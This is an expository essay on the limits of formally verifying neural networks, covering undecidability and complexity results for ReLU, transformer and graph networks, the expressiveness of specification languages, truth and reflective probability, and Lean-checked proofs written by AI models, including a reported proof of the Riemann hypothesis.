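NP-completeness does not mean that a verifier has to try nearly every case. The exponential time hypothesis holds that some NP-complete problems require roughly that, but in October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had disproved it. Russell Impagliazzo, who proposed the hypothesis with Ramamohan Paturi, expected no immediate consequences for most people even if the result is confirmed (*Shock, vindication, regret*, The Standard). A disproof would not by itself provide a fast verifier, since an algorithm can be much faster than exhaustive search and still be far too slow.

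### Running the network again and again

A network that steers a vehicle runs many times, and each output affects its next input. Suppose one network N describes the whole cycle, mapping the current state x to the next one. Verification then means determining whether the sequence x, N(x), N(N(x)) and so on ever enters a forbidden region. Bournez and colleagues show that this is undecidable for ReLU networks with four neurons per layer, because such networks can simulate any Turing machine.

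To do this, the network has to store an endless tape of 0s and 1s in a single number. Ordinary binary fractions don't work, because the tapes 0111... and 1000... would become the same number, just as 0.999... equals 1 in decimals. Reading the first symbol would also require a function that jumps at one half, which a ReLU network can't compute because its output is continuous.

The construction therefore uses base 4, with the digit 1 for the symbol 0 and the digit 3 for the symbol 1. The symbols 101 become the digits 3, 1, 3, which represent 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 55/64. If the rest of the tape contains only 0s, the remaining digits are all 1 and add another 1/192.

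A number whose first digit is 1 lies between 1/4 and 1/2, and one whose first digit is 3 lies between 3/4 and 1. The network can read the digit with a function that equals 1 up to 1/2, rises steadily to 3 at 3/4, and stays there. No valid tape falls between 1/2 and 3/4, where the function is rising. To remove the digit, the network multiplies the number by 4 and subtracts the digit. For the three symbols alone, this gives 4 × 55/64 − 3 = 7/16, whose digits are the remaining 1 and 3. To put a new digit in front, the network adds the digit to the number and divides by 4.

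The network's state consists of four numbers between 0 and 1. The first stores the tape to the left of the machine's head. The second stores the machine's current state, followed by the tape from the head onwards. When the head moves, a digit moves from one of these numbers to the other. The third number is scratch space.

The fourth number flags invalid inputs and is the new part of the construction. Verification problems usually allow a whole box of starting points, and almost none of these encode a tape. From a point that doesn't, the network might enter the forbidden region even though the Turing machine never halts. The network can't avoid this by first converting every point into a valid tape. Any continuous path between two valid tapes passes through invalid points, so a continuous function that outputs only valid tapes must send the whole box to a single tape.

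The network checks the leading digits before every step of the simulation. The flag starts at 0, rises if the check finds a digit other than 1 or 3, and never falls. For example, 1/8 has the base-4 digits 0 and 2, so if the first number starts at 1/8, the check raises the flag to 1/2. The forbidden region contains only points where the flag is 0, so the network can never enter it from this start. It can enter the region only by simulating a machine that halts.

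How hard the problem is depends on the limit on the number of steps:

- If the limit is written in unary, as a row of tally marks, the problem is NP-complete. The description of the problem is then at least as long as the run.
- If the limit is written in binary, the problem is NEXP-complete. Twenty binary digits are enough for a limit of a million steps, so checking a proposed solution can take exponential time. NEXP is the class of problems whose solutions a program can check within such a time.
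- If there is no limit, the problem is undecidable.

No polynomial-time algorithm solves a NEXP-complete problem. This is a theorem, whereas the corresponding statement about NP-complete problems is a conjecture.

When there is no limit on the number of steps, a program can list all the unsafe networks by looking for a violation within one step, then two, and so on, but no program can list all the safe ones. Accepting a rough answer does not help, because Bournez and colleagues prove that no program can always estimate the lowest output the repeated network will ever reach, even to within 0.2.

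### Sigmoid, tanh and Tarski's problem

Some networks use smooth functions instead of ReLU. The sigmoid function, eˣ/(eˣ + 1), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. Both involve the exponential function, so verifying these networks exactly goes beyond the theory that Tarski proved decidable. Tarski asked whether the theory would still be decidable with the exponential function added, a question known as Tarski's exponential function problem.

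*DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) proves that verification is decidable for networks that can combine ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and ln(ReLU(x) + 1) exactly when Tarski's theory with exponentials is decidable. One direction is straightforward, because questions about such a network translate into sentences about exponentials. The other direction is more surprising, because a network layer can multiply a variable only by a constant, whereas Tarski's theory allows products of two variables. But logarithms and exponentials reduce multiplication to addition, since xy = e^(ln x + ln y) for positive x and y.

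Tarski's problem is still open. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved in 1996 that the theory is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true. For real numbers, the conjecture is that if n numbers are linearly independent over the rational numbers, then some n of the numbers and their exponentials are not related by any polynomial equation with integer coefficients. Applied to 1 and e, it implies that no such equation relates e and eᵉ.

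Schanuel's conjecture, which rules out unexpected equalities, matters because a program has to recognise when two expressions are equal. If they differ, the program will eventually find the difference by calculating both to more and more digits. But it can't confirm that they are equal this way, because expressions that agree to a billion digits might still differ further on.

Berarducci and Gallinaro (2026), in *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field*, still have to assume the conjecture to prove decidability, and note that decidability is equivalent to a weaker form of it. D'Aquino and Eterović (2026), in *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel*, still treated the conjecture as unproved in November 2026.

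The usual way of proving undecidability, which is to define the whole numbers and so obtain Robinson arithmetic, does not work here. Wilkie's work shows that any set of real numbers definable in the language with exponentials consists of finitely many points and intervals. The whole numbers are infinitely many separate points, so no formula in this language defines them. Adding the sine function would make them definable, because sin(πx) is zero exactly when x is a whole number. The theory with exponentials, sine, π and the logarithm of 2 is undecidable.

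If Tarski's theory is undecidable, incompleteness affects even a single pass through a network. Any sound formal system that can express these questions would fail to prove or refute the safety of at least one network in Isac and colleagues' family. Otherwise, listing the system's theorems would decide every case.

Engineers can avoid the problem by tolerating a small error, for example by asking whether an output can come within one millionth of 0 rather than whether it can reach exactly 0. A program then needs only enough digits to tell clear cases apart. Isac and colleagues cite earlier work showing that reachability with such a tolerance is NP-complete. Bournez and colleagues prove that it remains NP-complete for networks with at most six neurons per layer and any of the common smooth functions. In their version, the verifier must distinguish networks that come within δ of the forbidden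 region from those that always stay more than 2δ away, and may give either answer for networks in between.

### Inputs of unlimited size

The networks discussed so far take in a fixed number of values, but a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, takes in text of varying length. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies transformer encoders that read a whole text and accept or reject it, as a spam filter does. It shows that if the length of the text is unlimited, whether a given encoder accepts at least one text is undecidable, even though the encoder reads each text in a single pass.

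The proof uses tiles with coloured edges. The input lists the tiles in a pattern row by row, and the encoder accepts it only if neighbouring tiles match. Such patterns can record the run of a Turing machine, with each row showing the tape at one moment. The encoder only has to check this record, not run the machine, and one pass is enough because it can compare many places in the input at once. An acceptable input exists exactly when a complete record exists, and the record may have any length.

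The proof uses an idealised form of attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to select and combine parts of the text. All the weight goes to the positions with the highest score, whereas real models usually spread it out. The result still holds with limited precision, where the number of bits in each number grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. For a text of a million tokens, that is about 20 bits, or a small multiple of this, which is enough to identify any position in the text.

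Limiting the length of the text makes the problem decidable, because only finitely many texts remain. The problem is then NP-complete if the limit is written in unary and NEXP-complete if it is written in binary. Fixing the number of bits used for each number also makes the problem decidable, even with no limit on length. The network then cannot tell apart all the positions in a very long text, so its information about position has to repeat. Sälzer and colleagues prove that this version is still NEXP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NEXP.

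Graph networks raise a similar difficulty. They process objects, called nodes, such as the accounts in a social network, and the connections between them. In each layer, every node adds up values from its neighbours and combines the sum with its own. Some designs also add up values from all nodes in the graph. A verifier may have to consider graphs of any size, in which a node can have any number of neighbours.

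Verification can be decidable even when nodes may have any number of neighbours. *Degree-Bounded Satisfiability of Local MPNNs with Sum Aggregation Is NEXPTIME-Hard* (Sälzer, 2026) summarises what is known about networks that use exact arithmetic. Suppose the nodes carry labels from a finite set and each node adds up only its neighbours' values. If the neurons use a ReLU capped at 1, verification is decidable and PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. With ordinary ReLU, whose values can grow without limit, it is undecidable. It is also undecidable with the capped ReLU if a layer can combine sums over neighbours with sums over the whole graph.

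Sälzer's own theorem concerns graphs whose labels can be any fraction. Limiting how many neighbours each node can have makes verification decidable for these graphs, but it is NEXP-complete even with a limit of three. The proof idea came from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The input graph again contains a record of a Turing machine's run, this time in its labels. One node stores the first and last configurations of the run, two neighbours store the endpoints of its two halves, and so on down to single steps. Repeatedly halving a run of a million steps takes about 20 levels, so reports of errors can reach the top node in about 20 layers.

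Storing every number in a small, fixed number of bits (quantisation) also makes verification decidable for graph networks. *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (Chernobrovkin, Sälzer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the problem is then PSPACE-complete if nodes use only their neighbours' values, and NEXP-complete if they also use sums over the whole graph. Limiting the number of nodes makes it NP-complete.

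The table gives the difficulty of finding a violation, or an input that the network accepts.

| Network | Conditions | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, one pass | Exact arithmetic | NP-complete |
| ReLU, repeated, width 4 | Exact arithmetic, step limit in unary | NP-complete |
| ReLU, repeated, width 4 | Exact arithmetic, step limit in binary | NEXP-complete |
| ReLU, repeated, width 4 | Exact arithmetic, no step limit | Undecidable |
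| ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and ln(ReLU(x) + 1), one pass | Exact arithmetic | Open, equivalent to Tarski's problem |
| Sigmoid or tanh, one pass | Small error allowed | NP-complete |
| Transformer encoder | Text of any length, exact or logarithmic precision | Undecidable |
| Transformer encoder | Limited length | NP-complete (limit in unary) or NEXP-complete (in binary) |
| Transformer encoder | Text of any length, fixed precision | Decidable, but NEXP-hard |
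| Graph network, sums over neighbours, ordinary ReLU | Any graph with finitely many kinds of label, exact arithmetic | Undecidable |
| Graph network, sums over neighbours, ReLU cut off at 1 | Limited number of neighbours, any fractions as labels | NEXP-complete |
| Graph network | Any graph, fixed precision | PSPACE-complete, or NEXP-complete with sums over the whole graph |

### A network that set theory cannot prove safe

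Undecidability leads to incompleteness for networks just as it does for programs. Standard set theory, ZFC, is ZF plus the axiom of choice. Gödel proved that adding this axiom cannot introduce a contradiction, so ZFC is consistent exactly when ZF is. Reshetnikov's 215-state Turing machine searches for a ZF proof that 0 = 1, and it therefore runs forever exactly when ZFC is consistent.

Bournez and colleagues' construction turns this machine into a ReLU network N with four neurons per layer. We can choose a single starting point whose first number is 1/3, or 0.111... in base 4, which represents a blank tape. The second number, also in base 4, begins with four digits for the machine's initial state and continues with 1s forever. Four digits are enough because their 4⁴ = 256 combinations cover all the machine's states. The other two numbers are 0. The forbidden region contains every point where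 the second number begins with the digits for the halting state and the flag is 0.

N enters the forbidden region exactly when the machine halts, so N is safe exactly when ZFC is consistent. ZFC can prove this equivalence. If ZFC proved that N is safe, it would also prove its own consistency, which the second incompleteness theorem rules out for a consistent system. So if ZFC is consistent, N is safe but ZFC cannot prove it. If ZFC is also sound, it cannot prove that N is unsafe either.

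ZFC can prove that N stays out of the region for any particular number of steps by following the calculation, but it cannot prove that N stays out at every step. If we add "ZFC is consistent" to ZFC as an axiom, the safety of N follows immediately in the resulting stronger system.

The stronger system also has a safety claim it cannot prove, and this does not require a new network. A universal Turing machine can run any other Turing machine from a description on its tape. Bournez and colleagues' construction converts a universal machine into one fixed network U, whose starting point determines which machine it simulates. For every consistent formal system F with enough arithmetic to carry out this argument, some starting point makes U search for a contradiction in F. U is safe from that starting point, but F cannot prove it.

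### What finite precision changes

All this depends on exact arithmetic. A computer that stores each of the four numbers in 64 bits can represent at most 2²⁵⁶ states, or about 10⁷⁷. After at most that many steps, the network must have either entered the forbidden region or returned to an earlier state, after which it repeats forever. So a program can decide whether the network is safe, and the steps of the calculation give a proof of the answer even in Robinson arithmetic.

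The network differs slightly when it runs on such a computer, because standard 64-bit arithmetic cannot store 1/3 exactly. The nearest number it can store is too small by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷, and the network multiplies this error by 4 each time it removes a digit from the blank tape. After 27 removals in a row, the stored number is exactly 0. Its first digit is now 0 instead of 1, so the next check raises the flag, and the network can never enter the forbidden region, whether or not ZFC is consistent.

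A proof that treats a network's weights and intermediate values as exact numbers may not hold for the network a computer runs, because the computer rounds those values. A verifier has to account for this rounding before its proof applies to the hardware.

Verification can still take impractically long at finite precision. A computer checking a billion states per second would need more than 10⁶⁰ years to check 10⁷⁷ states. Cleverer methods can avoid checking every state, but some verification problems for fixed-precision transformers and graph networks are NEXP-hard, so no algorithm can solve all their cases in polynomial time.

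Low-precision networks are also practical. Chernobrovkin and colleagues tested graph networks with their weights reduced to eight bits, and accuracy generally changed by no more than about 1 per cent. Their hardness result therefore covers networks that engineers have good reason to use.

### One trained network

Like Rice's theorem, the results in the table are about whole classes. NEXP-hardness, for example, describes how the time needed to verify the worst cases grows with their size, not how hard it is to verify a particular trained network.

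In *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features*, Tumlin, Wooding and colleagues (2026) verified trained graph networks that predict how electricity flows through a grid. They asked how far the predictions could move if the measurements were slightly wrong, using standard test grids with 24, 39 and 118 connection points. Each grid was fixed, so they did not have to consider graphs of every size, and the undecidability results for graph networks did not apply.

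Their method follows the whole set of possible inputs through the network. It calculates the effect of each multiplication and addition exactly. Where a ReLU neuron might receive either a positive or a negative value, it replaces the true set of results with a slightly larger set that is easier to describe. If the final set lies entirely within the permitted range, the network is certainly safe for those inputs. If part of it lies outside, the network may be unsafe, or the approximation may have added outputs that the network cannot produce. The method is sound but not complete, so the undecidability theorems do not rule it out. Sälzer and colleagues make the same point about the transformer verification methods then available, none of which was complete.

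The amount of computation needed to verify a ReLU network also depends on details that the table leaves out. If a neuron's input stays positive for every allowed picture, the verifier has only one case to consider for that neuron. Only neurons whose input can change sign add to the number of cases. If 20 neurons in a network of a million have inputs that can change sign within the allowed inputs, there are at most about a million cases. Bournez and colleagues say that the number of such neurons governs how much computation complete verifiers need in practice, and that their worst-case results do not by themselves explain how verifiers perform on trained networks.

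Bournez and colleagues also doubt that their undecidability result extends to networks that never increase the distance between two states. Their simulation depends on multiplying by 4 to bring the next digit to the front, which such a network cannot do. Some designs enforce this restriction. Bournez and colleagues believe that it makes verification with a step limit easier, but they leave the question open.

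ZFC cannot prove a safety claim about the network that searches for contradictions in ZFC. But to get this result, we had to choose the network's weights for that purpose, let it run forever and give it exact arithmetic. Engineers can often limit the running time. A ReLU controller that makes 100 decisions a second for an hour runs 360,000 times, and whether it can reach a forbidden state in that time is decidable, even with exact arithmetic.

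## What can a specification language not express or settle?

Before a program can check whether a system is safe, someone has to define "safe" in a fixed formal language. The choice of language limits what the specification can require and what anyone can find out about it. These limits are the same for every system. One example is the specification "answer 'yes' if the set theory ZF is consistent, and 'no' otherwise". If ZF is consistent, a program that always prints "yes" satisfies it, and so does a person who always says "yes", but ZF can't prove this of either. Both are easy to understand, so the difficulty comes entirely from the specification.

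A developer can ask whether a given system meets a specification, or whether any behaviour at all could meet it. The second question matters because a specification may contradict itself, and it can be hard to answer even though it involves no particular system. The table gives the answers for four languages.

| Language | Could any behaviour meet the specification? | Does a given system meet it? |
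|---|---|---|
| Linear constraints on inputs and outputs | Decidable | Decidable for one pass through a ReLU network |
| Linear temporal logic | Decidable | Decidable for finite-state systems |
| HyperLTL | Undecidable | Decidable for finite-state systems |
| Arithmetic | Undecidable | Undecidable, even for a program that only prints "yes" |

### Constraints on inputs and outputs

Researchers enter their verifiers in an annual competition, which supplies the networks and the specifications. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that each specification describes a counterexample. A verifier scores 10 points for finding one or for proving that none exists, and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

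The specifications are written in a format called VNN-LIB. A sample in *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) describes a counterexample in which ten inputs are 0 and the first output is no larger than the second. If the outputs are scores for two labels, a proof that no such counterexample exists shows that the network gives the first label a higher score on that input. Replacing each 0 with a small range turns this into a robustness specification.

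VNN-LIB has no "for all" or "there is". A specification can only describe which values would count as a violation, and the verifier searches for such values. A specification therefore cannot require that a network be able to produce every output, because a violation would be an output that no input produces, which is a claim about all inputs. Bollig defines a language that adds "for all" and "there is" to linear constraints. Verification remains decidable for ReLU networks, because these specifications translate into Tarski's theory of the real numbers.

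Bollig's language can also require fairness, for example that two loan applicants who differ only in gender get the same decision, which involves applying the same network to two inputs. The first version of VNN-LIB allowed only one network with one input, so developers had to merge two copies of the network into a single file. Version 2.0, released in 2026, allows several networks, and its grammar lets users multiply variables.

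With multiplication, decidability depends on which numbers the variables stand for. Tarski's procedure still settles every such question about a ReLU network over the real numbers, but Matiyasevich's theorem implies that the questions would be undecidable over all the integers. Version 2.0 requires users to declare a number type, such as 64-bit floating-point numbers. Such types have finitely many values, so exhaustive search could in principle settle every question.

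A simple specification can be ambiguous if nobody says how to treat rounding. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that satisfied the constraints only within a small tolerance, so one verifier could correctly report that no violation existed while another got credit for finding one. Since 2026, a counterexample's input has to satisfy the constraints exactly. A counterexample whose output misses by at most 0.0001 still earns full points, but the organisers no longer use it to penalise verifiers that reached the opposite verdict.

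### One run over time

A thermostat operates over time, unlike a single pass through a network. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes a run as an endless sequence of moments, and certain basic statements are true or false at each moment. It combines these statements using "and", "not", "next" and "until", from which one can define "always" and "eventually". Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, gives the example G(a → F b), which means that whenever a is true, b is true then or later. For a thermostat, a could be "the room is too cold" and b "the heater is on".

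A program can decide whether a system with finitely many states satisfies an LTL formula on all its runs. It can also decide whether any conceivable run could satisfy the formula, which is a PSPACE-complete problem. For example, it would detect that no heater can be on at infinitely many moments and also stay off forever after some moment.

LTL can't express the requirement that the heater be off at every second moment and either on or off in between, although a decidable extension of LTL can. Other requirements are missing from a specification only because the developer didn't think to include them. For example, the formula G(a → F b) sets no deadline, so a heater that comes on after a hundred years satisfies it, even though LTL can express a deadline of ten moments by listing the next ten.

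### Several runs at once

Some requirements concern how runs relate to each other. Suppose a hospital's computer must not reveal patients' records to the public. A public output might look harmless in any single run and still reveal a secret, because different records would have produced a different output. HyperLTL, introduced in 2014, extends LTL with "for every run" and "there is a run". One of Finkbeiner's examples, observational determinism, requires that any two runs with the same public input have the same public output at every moment. Another, noninference, requires that for every run there is a second run that looks the same to the public but has a dummy value in place of the secret input.

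For a finite-state system, a program can decide whether each requirement holds. Observational determinism takes less computation to check because its definition uses only "for every run". Each additional switch between "for every" and "there is" can make the computation exponentially longer.

No program can decide, for every HyperLTL formula, whether some set of runs satisfies it. A formula can require one run to record the starting tape of a Turing machine, and require that for every run there is another that records the tape one step later. Some set of runs satisfies this formula if the machine never halts, but none does if it halts, because the last tape then has no successor. A program that decided satisfiability would thus decide the halting problem. A verifier that checks a given finite-state system avoids this problem because the system already determines the set of runs.

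*Deciding Hyperproperties* (2016) shows that satisfiability is decidable for HyperLTL formulas in which every "there is" comes before every "for every", but undecidable for any part of HyperLTL that includes all formulas of the form "for every run there is a run". Noninference has this form. Developers can still search larger and larger finite sets of runs for one that satisfies a formula, but if none does, the search never ends.

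Fortin, Kuijer and colleagues (2023) prove in *HyperLTL Satisfiability Is Highly Undecidable* that deciding HyperLTL satisfiability is as hard as answering any question of the form "is there a set of numbers that meets this arithmetical condition?" This makes it harder than deciding arithmetical truth. A program given correct answers about HyperLTL satisfiability could decide every sentence of arithmetic.

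### Arithmetic

The language of arithmetic can describe what a program does with numbers of any size. For example, it can express the requirement that for every n, the program halts and outputs a prime larger than n. A developer can prove this for a program that tests the numbers after n one at a time, because Euclid proved there are infinitely many primes. But by Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it meets the requirement.

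The language of arithmetic can also express specifications that, like the one about ZF, are hard to settle even for trivial systems. For any arithmetical sentence S, one can write the specification "print 'yes', and S". A program that prints "yes" meets this specification exactly when S is true. A method for deciding whether programs meet arithmetical specifications would therefore also decide which arithmetical sentences are true.

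### Asserting only true sentences

"Assert only true sentences" seems a natural requirement for any system that answers questions, but if the system answers in the language of arithmetic, the requirement can't be written in that same language. A developer would need a formula Truthful(m) that holds of exactly those programs m that assert only true sentences. For any sentence A, there is a program that asserts only A, and its code can be calculated from the code of A. Truthful would hold of that program exactly when A is true, so the formula would give a definition of arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out.

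A richer language doesn't remove the problem, because the theorem holds for every consistent formal system above a minimal level of expressiveness, as Weaver (2025) notes in *Truth and meaningfulness*. Set theory can define arithmetical truth, so it can state the requirement for a system that asserts only sentences of arithmetic. If the system also asserts sentences of set theory, the developer needs a still richer language, and so on.

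Campbell-Moore (2016), in *Self-Referential Probability*, repeats the philosopher Saul Kripke's objection to such hierarchies, that ordinary language has a single word "true", which applies to sentences of every kind. Logicians have also tried adding "true" to a language as a new symbol governed by axioms, instead of defining it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth*, they must formulate these axioms very carefully because of the liar paradox.

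A system can still be truthful despite these limits. A program that prints only "1 + 1 = 2" prints nothing false, whatever language its developer uses. Tarski's theorem is about which formulas exist in a language, and a system can answer questions correctly without a formula that defines correctness. Majumdar nevertheless includes the theorem among the results that supposedly leave every sufficiently expressive reasoning system with tasks it cannot solve.

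The system's own language can express restricted versions of the requirement. A network with a bounded context can assert only finitely many sentences, so the developer could in principle write a condition for each one, such as "if the network asserts '1 + 1 = 2', then 1 + 1 = 2" or "if it asserts '91 is prime', then 91 is prime". Joined together, these conditions would form a single, absurdly long sentence of arithmetic. It wouldn't need a formula for truth, because it repeats each sentence instead of calling it true.

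A shorter way is to limit how complicated the sentences can be. As *Varieties of truth definitions* (2023) notes, arithmetic can define partial truth predicates, which work for only some of its sentences. An equation between particular numbers is true if both sides have the same value. "There is a number x such that ..." is true if the rest is true for some value of x. Each further switch between "there is" and "for all" adds a switch to the definition, so no single formula works for every sentence. But one formula works for all sentences with up to ten switches, which is more than mathematicians normally need. The requirement "assert only true sentences with at most ten switches" can therefore be stated in arithmetic.

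A specification language can express requirements that we have no general way to check. No program can decide which sentences are true, even among those with a single "there is", because these include every claim that a particular program halts.

### A probability that is almost right about itself

Replacing truth with a probability for each sentence doesn't help a developer if the probabilities have to match the truth exactly. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) uses Tarski's theorem to show that no formula of arithmetic defines a probability function that gives every true sentence of arithmetic a probability of 1 and every false one a probability of 0.

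In 2013, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a way to relax this demand. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, announced the result in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013). They add a symbol P to the language, so that sentences can be about the probabilities of sentences, including their own. The probabilities must be coherent, which means that they come from a probability distribution over complete, consistent theories. They must also obey a reflection principle, for every sentence A and all fractions a and b:

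If a < P(A) < b, then P("a < P(A) < b") = 1.

For example, if P gives A a probability of 0.7, then P gives a probability of 1 to the statement that A's probability is between 0.69 and 0.71. Christiano and his coauthors prove that for any consistent theory with enough arithmetic, some coherent P obeys this principle and gives every axiom of the theory a probability of 1.

The principle applies only to ranges that exclude their endpoints. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence L that is equivalent to "P(L) is less than 1", a version of the liar paradox. If P also had to assign probability 1 to true statements about its exact values, L would produce a contradiction.

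- If P(L) were 1, P would be certain of this, and therefore certain that L is false. But then P(L) would be 0.
- If P(L) were less than 1, P would be certain of this, and therefore certain of L. But then P(L) would be 1.

*Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) derives a similar contradiction from a rule that covers only sentences with probability 1, in a theory that gives probability 1 to everything it proves.

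Under the reflection principle, the second half of the argument still works. If P(L) were 0.9, for instance, P would assign probability 1 to P(L) being below 0.95, and therefore to L, which is a contradiction. The same reasoning rules out every other value below 1, so P(L) must be 1. But the first half fails, because the principle never requires P to assign probability 1 to P(L) being exactly 1. P assigns probability 1 to P(L) being above any given fraction less than 1, such as 0.999. It also assigns probability 1 to P(L) being below 1, since this is equivalent to L. Any finite number of these claims are consistent. P is therefore accurate about P(L) to within any margin, but wrong about its exact value.

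Campbell-Moore describes a more ordinary case. Alice's boss dislikes confident people and will promote her if and only if her degree of belief that she will be promoted is below 1/2. If Alice knows this rule and her beliefs follow the reflection principle, her degree of belief must be exactly 1/2. If it were higher, she would be certain of that, and therefore certain that she would not be promoted. If it were lower, she would be certain that she would be promoted. At 1/2, she is certain that her degree of belief lies between 0.499 and 0.501, but thinks it as likely to be below 1/2 as not.

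A developer could now write "assert a sentence only if its probability is above 0.99" in the language itself, and the rule would cover sentences about P. This rule is weaker than requiring truthfulness, because P(L) is 1 and the system could therefore assert L even though L is false. The reflection principle also doesn't make P right about anything except P. For example, the theory might be Peano arithmetic with the added axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". That theory is consistent if Peano arithmetic is, but P would be certain of a falsehood about arithmetic and still obey the principle.

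No program can compute such a P if the theory includes Peano arithmetic, for the same reason that no program can compute a logical inductor's limiting probabilities. Christiano and his coauthors use a fixed-point theorem to prove that P exists, but the theorem does not provide a way to calculate it.

*Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves that if P is coherent and satisfies the reflection principle, then P assigns probability 0 to the combined claim that P is coherent and satisfies a general version of the principle stated inside the language. This resembles the second incompleteness theorem.

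### Two meanings of "complete"

A specification is incomplete in Gödel's sense if it leaves some sentence of its language unsettled. When people call a specification incomplete, they more often mean that it leaves out some behaviour the designer cares about. A specification can be complete in either sense without being complete in the other.

Suppose a thermostat's specification uses a language that can express addition and comparison of temperatures, which are real numbers, and the statement "the heater is on at temperature t". The specification contains the usual axioms for adding and comparing real numbers, plus one more axiom, that for every t, the heater is on at t if and only if t is below 19 degrees.

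This specification is complete in Gödel's sense. In any sentence of the language, we can replace "the heater is on at t" with "t is below 19". The result is a sentence about adding and comparing real numbers, and a program can decide whether any such sentence is true. For example, we can prove from the specification that if the heater is on at one temperature, it is on at every lower one, and we can refute the claim that the heater is on at some temperature above 25 degrees.

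But the owner also wants the heater to stay off while a window is open. The specification omits this because its language has no word for windows. The specification settles every sentence in that language, so a search for unsettled sentences would not reveal the gap. Adding a word for windows and another axiom would not be enough to fix it. The existing axiom requires the heater to be on at 15 degrees whether or not a window is open, so the new axiom would conflict with it, and the developer has to change the old one. By contrast, adding a Gödel sentence to a consistent theory that leaves it unsettled never causes a contradiction.

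Suppose the developer corrects the rule about windows, writes the new specification in a language that includes whole-number arithmetic, and adds Peano's axioms. If the specification is consistent, Rosser's theorem shows that it is incomplete in Gödel's sense, meaning that it leaves some sentence unsettled, such as a claim that a certain program never halts. But it still determines when the heater is on, and it can include everything the owner wants.

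Gaps like the open window therefore do not follow from Gödel's theorem. A specification that settles every sentence of its language can still have them, and one that leaves some sentences unsettled can be free of them. Some gaps arise because the developer forgot a requirement, as with the heater that comes on after a hundred years, and others because nobody knows how to write the requirement down, as with defining which pictures show a dog.

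## When a network writes proofs and a program checks them, which one is limited?

Mathematicians can usually state exactly what they want to prove, whereas nobody can specify exactly which pictures show a dog. A language model can therefore look for a proof while a much simpler program checks every step. The model makes mistakes, and Gödel's theorems apply directly only to the checker, because it implements a formal system.

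### Proposing and checking

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical definitions and proofs, and a small program called the kernel checks the proofs. Lean treats every statement as a type and every proof of it as an expression of that type, much as 7 is an expression of the type "whole number". For example, a proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. To check a proof, the kernel works out the expression's type and compares it with the statement.

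Language models rarely write these expressions in full. They write short commands, such as one that starts a proof by induction, and other programs expand the commands into an expression. Neither the model nor these programs need to be reliable. If a model submits a thousand faulty proofs and one correct one, the kernel rejects the faulty ones, which waste only computing time. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* contrasts "fuzzy and statistical" AI models with the literal checker.

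Checking also removes an obstacle to treating a network's output as a theory. If only statements with accepted proofs count as theorems, a false assertion such as "91 is prime" is excluded and cannot make the theory inconsistent.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … for numbers s above 1, and mathematicians have extended it to all complex numbers except 1. It is zero at every negative even number. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all its other zeros have real part 1/2, which would imply that the prime numbers follow their average distribution very closely.

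On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis written in 17 million lines of Lean. In the announcement, quoted in the blog post *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes finding the right setting for combining two ideas, after which Claude supplied dozens of surprising steps. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean community and the contributors to Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, certified the statement and the proof the day after the release. Kevin Buzzard, who helped verify it, told Hindustan Times that mathematicians now knew the proof was correct without knowing what it was.

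Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, released two shorter versions on 25 November. According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), one has about 300,000 lines and is easier to read, and the other has about 76,000.

Until then, the Riemann hypothesis could have been one of the true sentences that the standard axioms cannot prove. Jeffrey Lagarias showed in 2002 that it is equivalent to the claim that σ(n) is never greater than H + eᴴ ln H, where σ(n) is the sum of the divisors of a positive whole number n and H is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n. For n = 12, the divisors add up to 28, and the bound is about 28.3. A program can test one n after another and halt if it finds a violation, so the Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when this program never halts. The consistency of a formal system can also be stated as the claim that a certain program never halts.

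If the hypothesis had been false, a finite calculation would have refuted it, so it could have been neither provable nor refutable only if it was true. The Lean proof shows that Lean's axioms are enough to prove it. If they had not been, no network could have found a proof in Lean.

### The axioms fix what a network can get certified

A program could eventually list every theorem of Lean without a network, as it could for any formal system. A good network finds proofs of some of those theorems far sooner, but it cannot make Lean's kernel accept a proof that the rules do not allow.

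By Rosser's theorem, if Lean's theory is consistent, there are sentences it can neither prove nor disprove. This limit applies to every network that writes proofs for Lean, whatever the network's size or training. A network may also fail to find a proof that exists. No program can always distinguish this failure from the case where no proof exists, because provability in Lean is undecidable. If a network has failed for a year to prove a conjecture, its developer may not know whether to improve the network or add an axiom.

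### How much Lean can prove

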